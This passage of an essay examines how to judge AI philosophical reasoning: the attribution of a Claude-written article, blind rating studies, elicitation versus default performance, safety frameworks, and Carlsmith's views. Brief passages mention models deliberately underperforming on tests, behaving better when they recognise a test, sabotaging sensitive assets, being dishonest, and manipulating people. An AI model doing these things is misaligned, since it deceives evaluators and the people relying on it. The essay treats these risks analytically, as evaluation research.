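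Goldstein's other contributions are even harder to weigh. A good thesis is often the most difficult part of a philosophy article, and an editor may accept an article largely because the thesis is interesting. Goldstein chose the thesis himself, so we can't tell from the article whether Claude might have found an equally good one if asked. People also forget the human contribution quickly. Svensson describes the article as entirely written by Claude, although her account mentions the close supervision.

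This is a real case of the attribution problem, and a report on method can only partly solve it, because it can record what each party did but not what Claude would have produced without the help. A follow-up experiment could test that by giving the same version of Claude only the thesis and collecting ten complete drafts, then giving it the thesis and Goldstein's arguments and collecting ten more. Philosophers who had not seen the published article could compare all the versions without knowing their origin. If the drafts from the thesis alone were nearly as good as the published article, Claude would deserve most of the credit for the article's quality, apart from the choice of thesis. If those drafts contained serious errors that Goldstein had fixed, he would deserve much of that credit.

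The supervisor comparison is also apt because hiring committees can't learn much from a student's heavily supervised first article about what the student can do alone, so they ask for independent work.

### What one success leaves open

The article shows that Claude can write most of a paper that a respected journal will publish, given a thesis and an expert who corrects its drafts. However, the editors described publication as an experiment and may have been more willing to accept this article than an ordinary one.

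A single published article is very weak evidence of how often the process works. If 200 philosophers tried something similar, each with a 1% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance of at least one published article, and readers would seldom hear about the failed attempts. The same article could also have come from a process that works nearly every time.

The article provides even less evidence about default behavior, because people can produce and evaluate it without knowing how Claude answers a question without expert prompting. Suppose expert supervision reliably produces work that scores 0.85 for quality. The default answers might score 0.8 or 0.3, and the article would be the same either way. A person who reads it and then trusts a chatbot's quick reply about euthanasia is relying on a process that the article didn't test. Nor would a bad reply from a chatbot show that the article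 is bad.

Unsuccessful submissions might be better evidence about ordinary use. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) reports that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Editors could in principle estimate how often such papers succeed, but they would need to know how the authors prompted the model, since a rejected paper might come from one careless prompt or from weeks of work.

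Published papers have the same limitation. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), the philosopher Maximilian Noichl estimates that 12% of philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance, though he notes that the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms one tolerates. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how well models reason, because "some assistance" could mean that a model polished the English or that it came up with the main objection.

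### Three years of blind ratings

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about ordinary answers. It compared models with philosophers every year from 2023 to 2025. The study recruited 16 philosophy scholars and students in China, from undergraduates to professors, and 12 or 14 of them remained by the final year (the paper's text and its table of participants give different numbers).

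Each year, the participants proposed questions that they thought would best separate human answers from a model's. A model answered all the questions, each in a fresh session, while 11 other philosophers, all with doctorates, answered one question each. The participants then rated the anonymous answers from 1 to 5 on six criteria that they had devised together. These are the average scores:

| Year | Model | Model's score | Philosophers' score | Model's lead |
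|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | 0.44 |

The model's score rose by 1.50 points, but the philosophers' score also rose by 0.46, even though they were the same 11 people. The philosophers may have improved, the questions may have become easier, or the raters may have become more generous. The 1.04-point change in the model's lead is therefore a better measure of its progress than the rise in its own score.

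In 2025, the model scored higher on every criterion. Its largest lead was 0.7 points for coherence, where the top rating requires "elegant" and expressive writing. It led by 0.5 for rigor, 0.4 each for accuracy, clarity and depth, and 0.2 for originality. We would expect this pattern if fluent prose explained part of the lead. Meng and colleagues report no control for length or style.

The 0.2 lead in originality is also small enough to be luck. The paper gives no margins of error, but if the quality of the philosophers' answers varied with a standard deviation of 0.6, an average of 11 answers would have a standard error of about 0.18. The overall lead of 0.44 would be more than twice that, but the lead in originality would not be much larger than it.

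The philosophers may not have tried very hard, either. Participants received 40 yuan a year, about $6, which is unlikely to have motivated professors to do their best work. The study compares a model's immediate answer with a philosopher's quick answer to a stranger's question, not with a journal article. This may be a fairly even-handed comparison of what each produces without much effort.

The model apparently received each question without further guidance, so the result is evidence of something close to default behavior. But philosophers wrote the questions, and one asks for "a logically rigorous argument" that we have free will, with premises, inference and conclusion. Another asks the respondent to assume that beauty is objective and defend this view against a specific challenge. These requests already include much of what a skilled prompt would add to "Do we have free will?" A member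 of the public who types the shorter question might get a much weaker answer from the same model.

### Low opinions and high scores

In interviews in 2023, most of the same participants resisted using AI for philosophy. By 2024 many treated it as a useful assistant. In 2025 they grew more skeptical and questioned whether it could do philosophy at all, since, they said, it has no body and no life to be perplexed about. Yet in that year's blind test they rated its answers above those of professors.

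In *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, Weinberg (2026), who edits Daily Nous, discusses the version of the study published in 2026. The researchers think participants kept a fixed belief about AI even as their own ratings of it rose. They also suggest that the experience led participants to think harder about which parts of philosophy are distinctively human. Weinberg considers a less charitable explanation, that the philosophers were moving the goalposts, and suspects that they did some of both.

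The interviews and ratings may conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different tasks. In 2025, one participant described attacking a model's argument for free will by deriving an absurd consequence from it. The model repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. The blind test could not detect this weakness, because each answer was a single reply that nobody could challenge. A model could write excellent short essays and still be poor at revising its position when challenged.

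The distinction also matters for elicitation, because an expert who works with a model over several days needs it to respond well to objections, whereas a user with one question mainly needs a good first answer. Meng and colleagues could have tested responses to objections by having each participant send one objection to every author, human or model, and rating the replies blind.

### Tests of what a method adds

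Few studies compare a default answer in philosophy with the result of a more careful method. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) comes close. Participants chose a philosophical question, wrote an essay with ChatGPT on its default model, and then continued with a system the researchers had built. Many revised their essays substantially, though the study relies on their own remarks about how substantive the changes were.

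Everyone used ChatGPT first, however, so the revisions may be due to the extra time rather than to the system. A second look can help a lot on its own. For example, Emery Cooper's ratings for LMCA moved much closer to the group's final average after she rechecked them. A fairer test would have half the participants spend the additional time with ChatGPT, then have other people grade the essays blind.

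Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, writes that philosophers who ask a model for a paper either get an underwhelming one or have to guide it so closely that they wonder why they are using it. Strohmaier, who works on both AI and philosophy at Cambridge, agrees that the prose is often atrocious and that models tend to dwell on minor technical points. He also thinks there are no well-documented cases of AI solving a philosophical problem.

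He is optimistic anyway, because results improve with more spending on computing. A system can keep looking for counterexamples, formalize published theories and check whether a claim in metaphysics depends on one in semantics. He expects the most from areas such as decision theory and formal epistemology, where a program can verify some of the work. If he is right, the elicitation gap in these areas could keep growing for a long time as spending rises.

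Weinberg's overview of AI in the profession mentions a September 2026 study of models' philosophical skills and a writing contest, the *AI Philosophy Competition*. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic. A model had to write most of each essay, though humans could give some guidance, and entrants had to explain their methods in a report. Entries closed on October 31, 2026, and the organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods.

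The required reports should make the contest much more informative than a single published article. Judges can see whether the best essays came from long conversations, automated pipelines or simple requests, and whether several entrants succeeded with similar methods. Even so, it will be hard to isolate the effect of a method, because entrants chose their own topics and presumably submitted their best attempts, and someone with a clever pipeline may also be a better judge of essays. A brilliant winner would show what AI can produce with help, but the average entry would be better evidence of what a typical philosopher can get from it.

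The organizers could learn more by adding control essays. They might take the topics of 20 entries, prompt a current model with one plain sentence to write an essay on each, and mix the results in with the entries, unlabeled, for the judges. If the controls did about as well as the entries, the elaborate methods would have added little. The organizers could also rerun the winning method on topics its inventor did not choose.

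### Pensatura

Some philosophers are trying to build the method into software, so that users get expert-quality work without supplying the expertise. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing. It is meant to provide "philosophy on demand", or philosophical judgment that is good and quick enough to inform important decisions, such as how much authority an AI laboratory should give to a research system that helped design its own tests.

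Pensatura divides the work of answering a question into many AI tasks. Some are for investigating sources, others for developing arguments or examining objections, and another for assembling an answer. The system stores each argument with its premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so an objection can target either a premise or that claim. It also keeps rival interpretations of a source and distinguishes an improved argument from the author's original. Later inquiries can reuse or challenge any of this work.

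The prototype can also translate some arguments into Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true or mean what the author supposes. For example, Lean would accept a proof of the argument about Aunt Dahlia because the conclusion follows from the premises, but it can't determine whether the moral implications of the second premise defeat the argument's purpose. Pensatura's separate record of premises might help a reader find the point in dispute.

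Pensatura uses about 2 billion tokens a day, and Clay expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. The most expensive prompting method that Thomas and colleagues tested used about 12,500 tokens per question, so Pensatura's daily total is enough for roughly 160,000 such answers. A good result could therefore come from the system's careful structure or just from the number of tokens it uses. To separate these effects, Clay and Ontiveros could give the same underlying model the same number of tokens but a much simpler procedure, such as writing many essays and choosing one by repeated comparison.

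Somebody would still have to judge the results. Clay has no answer key, so he sensibly asks philosophers to help define success for such a system. Weinberg has deeper doubts. He questions whether philosophy is mainly about producing answers, and he worries about the drive for efficiency and what the technology might replace. But he thinks a system that came close to working would be fascinating and philosophically important.

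### Whether it matters who wrote the argument

Eric Schwitzgebel, who helped build the Dennett model, argues that philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions. According to Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), he accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever writes it. But readers don't have time to check every argument, so they need evidence about which ones deserve attention. He thinks expert authorship provides that evidence, because experts currently think better than models do and choose words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of.

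Schwitzgebel also argues that approving a model's text is not equivalent to writing it, because a reader can easily accept an approximate word without doing the writer's work of searching for the right one. If so, Goldstein's approval of Claude's drafts is weaker evidence of their quality than his authorship would have been. Schwitzgebel doesn't oppose every use of models in philosophical writing.

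Dale Miller replied that publication in a journal such as *Ethics* is strong evidence that a paper is worth reading, so it no longer matters much whether a human wrote it. Another commenter objected that published papers vary greatly in quality and that the author has usually thought about the topic more than any reviewer. Miller granted that he would favor a philosopher he respects but was unsure whether he should favor an unknown human over an AI.

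Who is right depends on how good peer review is. Suppose 30% of submissions by experts and 5% of submissions by models contain a worthwhile argument, and a journal accepts 25% of the worthwhile papers and 1% of the rest. Then 91% of its published papers by experts are worthwhile, compared with 57% of those by models, so authorship still matters a good deal. If the journal accepted only 0.05% of the rest, the figures would be over 99% and 96%, and Miller would be nearly right.

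If expert supervision raised the share of worthwhile AI-written submissions to the less selective journal from 5% to 20%, 86% of the AI-written articles it published would be worthwhile. Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore strongest against text from an unknown process, which readers have to judge by what models typically produce. It is weaker against an article with a credible report of how an expert supervised the work, and it will weaken further if models' default answers improve.

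Matthew Braham asked whether an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also not be worth reading. Such a proof would obviously be worth reading, and its origin would hardly matter once someone had checked it. Readers of moral philosophy have no comparable test, so evidence about the author is more valuable to them.

Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of expert word choice but objects to making human authorship a rule, because nobody can reliably verify it. Journals would have to rely on pledges and on editors' sense of what sounds human. In Braham's informal test, his colleagues identified the AI-written hotel reviews 53% to 66% of the time. Sam Duncan, who got 75%, pointed out that hotel reviews are short and formulaic, and that longer philosophical texts should be easier to identify. Pledges may not work well either. Another commenter cited a study by He and Bu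 in which only 76 of 75,000 academic papers disclosed the use of AI. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) also describes structural problems for scholars who are open about working with AI.

Daniel Kaufman raises a more fundamental objection in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026). He denies that philosophy is a search for truths that anyone or anything could add to a growing collection. He argues that philosophers have disagreed about free will and morality for millennia, that refuted theories keep coming back, and that beauty, value and obligation involve human feelings that a model lacks. He considers philosophy closer to literature than to science, so it matters whose voice an argument expresses. He also thinks that working alone with a chatbot neglects the conversation with colleagues that philosophy requires.

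One commenter answered that the lack of progress is a selection effect. Whether matter consists of atoms was once a philosophical question, and people stopped calling it philosophy when scientists answered it. Another, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, proposed that philosophers accumulate results about arguments even when they can't settle the big questions. For instance, they know which objections each theory of mind faces and which versions of a theory fail. Much of this work is trying objections and variations until one succeeds, and he expects AI to become extremely good at it.

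This reply fits how the LMCA raters work, since they can agree that an objection is strong while disagreeing about the conclusion. It also answers part of Kaufman's point about feelings. A model that has never felt obligation may still find a contradiction in a theory of obligation, and a human reader can check whether the contradiction is real. The lack of feeling would be more of a handicap when an argument depends on what some experience is like or how much a particular loss matters to someone.

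The reply doesn't address Kaufman's claim that philosophy expresses a particular person's outlook. If he is right, blind ratings of arguments leave out much of what makes philosophy valuable, and better prompting wouldn't help, because a model has no life of its own for a prompt to draw on.

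## Which measure should guide judgments of safety and trust

People have to decide now whether to release a model, follow its moral advice or give it research to do, even though philosophers still disagree about what makes their subject valuable. For dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, regulators and evaluators have settled on measuring elicited performance. Their reasons don't carry over easily to ethics and philosophy, where the usual danger is that people will rely on bad reasoning.

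### What the safety rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most advanced models. Developers who sign that part agree to test for severe risks with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, such as more reasoning time, extra tools, better prompts or fine-tuning. The elicitation must match the model's expected use and be at least as good as what people who might misuse the model could manage.

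The last requirement, matching expected use, covers more than default behavior. The Code's examples are to give the model the same tools and scaffolding that it will have in real products, and a plain question to a chatbot is only one expected use. The Code also applies elicitation to propensities, to measure the full range that a model is likely to show. An evaluator who follows it would therefore record how a model usually behaves and also look for conditions that make it unusually deceptive.

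Developers have similar rules. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Seven of them included elicitation. Microsoft's plans extended to prompt optimization and teams of models, with resources in line with those of likely attackers. OpenAI planned to test a version of each model that almost never refuses, using the best scaffolds available. It treated the result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model might do in the real world.

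Some reported results come from several attempts at each task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what eight companies report, mentions tests that a model passes if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on one attempt would pass such a test 83% of the time. This is a sensible way to measure the risk from an attacker who can try five times and see which attempt worked, but it suits moral questions less well because the person asking usually can't tell which of five answers is best.

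### Why evaluators want an upper bound

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) gives three reasons for measuring more than a model's performance as it stands. Someone could steal the model and fine-tune it. Users of a popular model will also try many prompts, and it is hard to predict how well the best ones will work. Finally, a developer might have trained the model to fail particular tests while keeping the underlying ability, which is harder to hide from an evaluator who tries to elicit it.

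A model's failure on a test is also much stronger evidence that it lacks an ability when the elicitation was strong. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can help someone make a weapon. If it can, weak elicitation would reveal this 40% of the time and strong elicitation 95%. If weak elicitation reveals no such ability, the chance that the model has it is still about 38%, compared with about 5% after strong elicitation.

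The difference between weak and strong elicitation can be large. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, elicitation can improve performance as much as training a model with 5 to 20 times more computing power. The institute also varies its elicitation to represent attackers with different skills and resources.

Testing can't establish an upper bound on a model's abilities, because someone may later find a better method. A companion report from METR (2024) therefore suggests adding a safety margin for abilities that later improvements could unlock. To estimate roughly how large this margin should be, METR measured how much modest extra effort improved agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

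It is prudent to assume that a potential weapon-maker will get a model's best possible performance, but that someone seeking advice will get something closer to its default. An evaluator who overestimates a model's ability to help with weapons may impose safeguards it doesn't need, while one who overestimates its moral reasoning may encourage people to follow bad advice.

### Which failures should count

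METR's guidelines divide failures into three kinds. "Spurious" failures have little to do with ability, and a bug fix, a general instruction or a little training would remove them. They include refusing on ethical grounds, submitting an answer without checking it, and describing what a task would involve instead of doing it. Evaluators should fix these failures or count the attempts as successes. "Real" failures, such as reasoning incorrectly about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators try to remove them using practice tasks, but any that appear in the final test count against the model. "Tradeoffs" are failures whose fix would cause trouble on other tasks. Evaluators can either correct them during the test or work on them using practice tasks and then treat them as real.

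By these standards, surveying views when asked for a verdict would probably be a spurious failure, and raising an objection that doesn't apply to the stated position would be a real one. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 50 good arguments, 30 noncommittal surveys and 20 bad arguments. Its default success rate is 50%. If an instruction to take a position turns 18 of the surveys into good arguments, the rate rises to 68%. Counting all 30 surveys as successes would make it 80%, which seems too generous, since a model may hedge when it has no good argument to give. In an overview of its evaluation resources, METR warns that mistakenly treating failures as spurious can overstate a model's ability.

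One of METR's criteria for a spurious failure of this kind is that attentive people without expertise can spot and correct it. Any user can notice a missing verdict and ask for one, but few can tell when an objection doesn't address the argument it is meant to refute. So ordinary users could close part of the elicitation gap themselves, or a developer could do it with a line in the system prompt, but closing the rest takes an expert.

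METR also counts it as a real failure when a model fails because it lacks a hint specific to one task. An evaluator therefore can't supply that hint during the final test, and under the same rule a philosopher couldn't put her own objection into a prompt. METR describes its categories as informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally, and nobody seems to have tried them in philosophy.

### Whether the rules cover ethics

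None of these rules requires separate testing of ethical or philosophical reasoning. The Code specifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its longer lists of possible sources of risk include misalignment with human values, unreliable performance, and using a model for purposes that don't suit its capabilities or propensities. A chatbot that gave millions of people poor moral advice might fall under any of these. Still, a developer could probably satisfy the Code without finding out how well its model argues about ethics.

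The frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but a few also cover tendencies that matter for moral advice. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation, and xAI would release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. That limit is very lenient, but it shows that a developer can make release depend on how a model tends to behave.

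Rules meant to prevent catastrophes understandably leave out ethics, because a bad argument about euthanasia won't cause a catastrophe. As a result, they offer little guidance on whether default or elicited reasoning should determine how much people trust a model.

### Judging a model by its default

The simplest argument for using default performance is that most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice see only its default answers, so those answers determine how much good or harm the advice does.

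Trust also depends on what someone does without being told. A financial adviser who reveals a conflict of interest only when a client asks the right question isn't trustworthy, even if the answer is honest. A model that considers an absent third party only when an expert tells it to has a similar defect. Schwitzgebel argued that readers who can't check every argument need evidence about the source of the arguments, and a chatbot's users are in the same position. Their best evidence would be a record of how the chatbot answers people like them.

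The main difficulty with relying on default performance is that the default differs between products that use the same model, and a provider can change it overnight. A good result from last month may be poor evidence about today's product.

A product's default behavior can change, which is a reason to repeat the test rather than measure something else. People rely on the product, including its settings, and need to know how it behaves. An evaluator could give it a fixed set of questions every day, use a program to detect changes in the verdicts, and call in expert graders only when the verdicts change. The default is still a poor guide to what the same model could do for someone who prompts it or sets it up differently, so it is the wrong measure of the risk that a model could help with weapons.

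### Judging a model by its best work

Performance under expert prompting matters to people who can provide that prompting. A philosopher deciding whether to use a model to look for objections needs to know how well it works with her prompts and corrections, and its replies to one-line prompts from other people are nearly irrelevant to her.

Performance under expert prompting may also predict future defaults, as it did with step-by-step reasoning. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have discovered hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. The AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments could become a cheap way to forecast what later models will do. A school writing a five-year policy should probably care more about performance under expert prompting than about today's default.

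The forecast is less reliable in philosophy. Developers could build step-by-step reasoning into their models because it helps with many kinds of problems and a computer can check the answers. A philosopher's best prompt may work for only one question, and developers have no automatic check to train against. They may also want their chatbots to stay neutral on contested questions, even if the models could argue well for a side.

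Measuring reusable prompts separately from tailored ones would answer much of this objection. Suppose a model scores 0.55 by default, 0.70 with an expert's general instructions and 0.85 when the expert tailors her prompt to each question. A developer could close half of the gap right away by putting the general instructions into the system prompt. To close the other half, the model would have to learn to do for itself what the expert does when she tailors a prompt. Only 0.70 is therefore a good short-term forecast of the default score, but the expert herself can count on 0.85.

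### Judging a model by its range

A third option is to measure how much a model's reasoning varies, or how bad it is at its worst. In Himmelreich's trolley experiments, a few words were enough to change GPT-4o's usual answer. Someone who gets a good answer from a model like that can't know whether a slightly different question would have produced the opposite advice. If a model's verdict is based on the morally relevant facts, it should stay the same when the question is reworded without changing those facts.

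The literal worst case, however, is useless as a measure because any model will give a terrible answer to some prompt, such as one that requests a terrible answer. The worst score also falls as an evaluator tries more wordings, just as the best score rises.

Evaluators can avoid this by choosing wordings in advance from the ways people actually ask the question and checking that they all mean the same thing. They can then average repeated runs of each wording and report the score that 95% of wordings exceed. This score is easy to interpret for a user, who will type only one of the wordings. Evaluators should report the overall average alongside it, because a model can have a narrow range of scores simply by giving the same shallow answer to every wording.

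### Weighting answers by use

If the goal is to improve the answers people get overall, we can weight each level of quality by how often it occurs. Let D be the quality of answers to bare questions, E the quality of answers to expert prompts, and p the share of use that is expert. Average quality is then

A = (1 − p) × D + p × E

Suppose 95% of questions come without expert prompts and get answers of quality 0.55, while 5% come with them and get 0.85. The average quality is 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.565, which is close to the default of 0.55 because so few questions come with expert prompts.

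| Change | New average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raise default quality by 0.1 | 0.660 | 0.095 |
| Raise elicited quality by 0.1 | 0.570 | 0.005 |
| Teach a tenth of all users to prompt like experts | 0.595 | 0.030 |
| Give every user expert-quality answers by default | 0.850 | 0.285 |

Improving a model's default reasoning does 19 times as much good as an equal improvement in its reasoning under expert prompting. It also does more good than successfully teaching a tenth of all users to prompt like experts. To match it by teaching alone, a developer would have to turn almost a third of its users into experts.

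These figures give every question equal weight. If an expert's question is typically 19 times as important as an ordinary one, the two improvements are worth the same. If it is 100 times as important, the expert's 5% of questions make up 84% of the total weight, and improving elicited quality is worth about five times as much. One question about how to test a powerful AI system could easily matter more than 100 questions about whether to attend a cousin's wedding, so the choice of weights can determine which improvement is worth more.

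An average is the wrong measure when a few very bad answers matter more than many slightly better ones. Suppose one model always gives advice of quality 0.55, and another gives 0.60 on 95% of questions and 0 on the rest. The second has a higher average, 0.57, but it would give worthless advice on 50,000 out of a million questions. If some of those questions came from people deciding whether to cut off a child or stop treatment for a parent, most of us would prefer the first model.

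Average performance is also the wrong measure of the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon, because one person in a million getting dangerous help hardly changes the average. An average also doesn't show whether errors are shared. A million people who all ask the same chatbot for advice may all get the same mistaken argument, whereas if they asked different friends, the mistakes would vary and people could argue about them. This can happen even though the average quality of the chatbot's advice is no lower than the friends'.

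### Matching the measure to the decision

No single measure suits every purpose, but the right one is often fairly clear once somebody says what they have to decide:

| Decision | Main measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model too dangerous to release? | Elicited performance plus a safety margin | Default answers, which can hide an ability that attackers would find |
| Should the public rely on its moral advice? | Default quality, with the rate of very bad answers and the spread across wordings | An expert's results, which most users won't get |
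| Should researchers give it part of a safety project? | Quality with the prompts, tools and checks that they will really use | Default answers, and the best result from many attempts |

Evaluators can judge a model's safety by capability alone only while the model is unable to cause serious harm. After that, they also need to know what it tends to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) considers AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and might be able to sabotage them. At first, a developer can argue that its models aren't capable of serious sabotage. As that becomes harder to show, the developer will probably also need monitoring, restrictions, and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

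Both kinds of evidence depend on the model behaving normally in tests. Models may recognize a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. They may also deliberately underperform, so that even careful elicitation misses an ability.

For public advice, the default score should be compared with what people would otherwise rely on. A chatbot with mediocre moral reasoning may still help someone whose alternative is an angry online forum, but harm someone who would otherwise have talked to a wise friend. The best test is whether people reason better with the chatbot than without it. Expert-prompted answers are useful here mainly because they show the developer how much the default could improve.

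### Delegating conceptual safety research

Conceptual safety research deals with questions about AI risk that experiments can't settle in time. For example, researchers may need to judge whether there is a sound argument that a new model will stay under human control. Releasing the model would test the argument, but too late to help if it was wrong.

Cooper and colleagues argue that once models can do conceptual reasoning as well as human experts, the output of AI, or of people working with it, might far exceed what people produce alone. It would matter a great deal whether this happened before or after models gained the most dangerous capabilities. The dangerous capabilities could easily come first, because models generally learn fastest when someone can check their answers. They cite an early 2026 METR report that found AI agents had much worse judgment than human experts but were exceptionally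 strong on problems where progress is easy to verify. Cooper and colleagues suggest selectively improving models' conceptual reasoning.

Better elicitation could let researchers get useful help from AI models sooner. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year, elicitation gains equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would give researchers a given level of ability about 8 to 16 months early. Nobody knows whether the gains are that large in conceptual work, and the prompting experiments in ethics give little reason to assume so. But even a few months could be valuable if researchers used them to work on the right problems.

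A measure used to judge safety and trust should include the time it takes to check a model's output. Suppose a model writes 100 objections to a safety argument, 10 of them are good, and an expert needs 10 minutes to evaluate each one. She spends 100 minutes for every good objection, and might do better to think of her own. If skilled prompting raises the number of good objections to 30, the time falls to about 33 minutes each. A measure based only on the best objection would not reflect this difference.

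The expert may accept some bad arguments because models write fluently, and a flawed argument that a system is safe could do more harm than no argument. Researchers could estimate this risk by planting errors in some of the model's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. They could also compare teams that use a model with teams that don't. They don't need to work out how much of the credit belongs to the model, because the decision depends on whether the whole team reaches better conclusions.

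Default behavior still matters to such a team. An expert can ask for objections to the assumptions she knows she is making, but she depends on the model to raise problems with the others without being asked. A model that answers her questions very well, but only as posed, could help her write a strong defense of the wrong plan.

### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

Future AI systems may have to do philosophy with no expert to prompt them. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, a 2026 essay on this subject by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes much of philosophy as a way to extend our concepts to unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes here for himself. We know how to apply "honest" to ordinary conversations, for example, but may be unsure how to apply it to an AI that can predict exactly how each possible sentence will affect a listener.

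Philosophers typically handle such cases by moving back and forth between general principles and judgments about examples, revising each until they fit together. Carlsmith thinks there may be no single correct way to do this, especially in ethics. Two reasonable people could start from the same moral practices and disagree about whether those practices permit medical experiments on pigs. He therefore wants AI to do "human-like" philosophy, the kind that humans would endorse on reflection. Humans may not all endorse the same kind, and he leaves open whose version an AI should follow.

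Carlsmith separates the capability for this kind of reasoning from the disposition to use it, which is close to the distinction between capability and propensity. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to gain the capability eventually, since a system that is better than humans at everything will be better at this too. The harder problem is making sure that the system actually reasons this way. Carlsmith calls this an elicitation problem, but skilled prompting by users can't solve it, because the system will often face such questions with no user there to prompt it. The relevant measure is therefore how it reasons by default, under its standing instructions.

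Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is also optimistic about capability, because it argues that philosophy needs no laboratory and that AI could presumably imitate whatever lets humans know things about it. In one of its scenarios, upgraded versions of current models make competent philosophical decisions without solving every problem.

But "eventually" may be too late. Carlsmith accepts that timing matters if people want help from earlier systems, and that developing the skill might take special effort. The 2024 blog post *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* complained that more people were visibly working on AI's drawings of hands than on its philosophical reasoning. The Conceptual Reasoning Index is a sign that this has begun to change, but in August 2026 even the best model scored well below the index's estimated ceiling.

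Carlsmith doesn't think AI has to get all of philosophy right to be safe. People constantly make philosophical mistakes, about whether a remark was dishonest or whether a fetus is a person, without causing a catastrophe. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to classify killing everyone as bad, and when it is unsure about a difficult case, it can often ask.

His main exception is manipulation. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systematically manipulated people, yet we don't have a good account of where legitimate persuasion ends. Direct brainwashing is clearly illegitimate, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify. A highly capable AI would face such cases all the time, because it could predict people's reactions much better than any parent or advertiser can. Asking people for guidance might not work, because the case might be too complicated to explain or there might not be time.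 Worst of all, the AI might know that people would say yes after one explanation and no after another, so it would be choosing their answer when it chose how to ask.

This affects the order in which people can safely delegate work. Carlsmith would first build AI that follows instructions and doesn't turn against people, then use it for research that doesn't require very human-like values. He includes much conceptual safety research here, because different kinds of thinkers might well converge on the same methods for predicting whether a technology is safe. That research could then help with more delicate questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space. But the risk of manipulation has to be addressed from the start, since the systems doing the early research would already be able to manipulate the researchers.

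The order seems sensible, though the first group may be smaller than he suggests. An argument that a system is safe often depends on what counts as harm, consent or deception, and researchers could introduce a philosophical mistake without noticing. It would help to separate the argument's predictions from its value judgments and have people review the value judgments more carefully.

Carlsmith also explains why human-like philosophy may be unusually hard to elicit. Researchers can grade an AI's forecasts of events a month away and test its safety arguments on systems that couldn't do much damage. They never get this kind of feedback in ethics, where even a consensus among philosophers might be wrong.

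Most of his proposals are for better examples and better evaluation. He recommends training on excellent human philosophy, using the best human judges, and then finding ways to evaluate work that is too difficult for those judges to assess. He also suggests letting models reflect on their own principles in a contained setting to see where the reflection leads. He is especially interested in examples of someone having to extend a principle to a new case while doing something else, which academic papers rarely provide. A test based on the same idea would give a model an ordinary task, such as drafting a fundraising letter to lonely retirees, and record whether it identifies manipulation as a concern before anyone mentions it.
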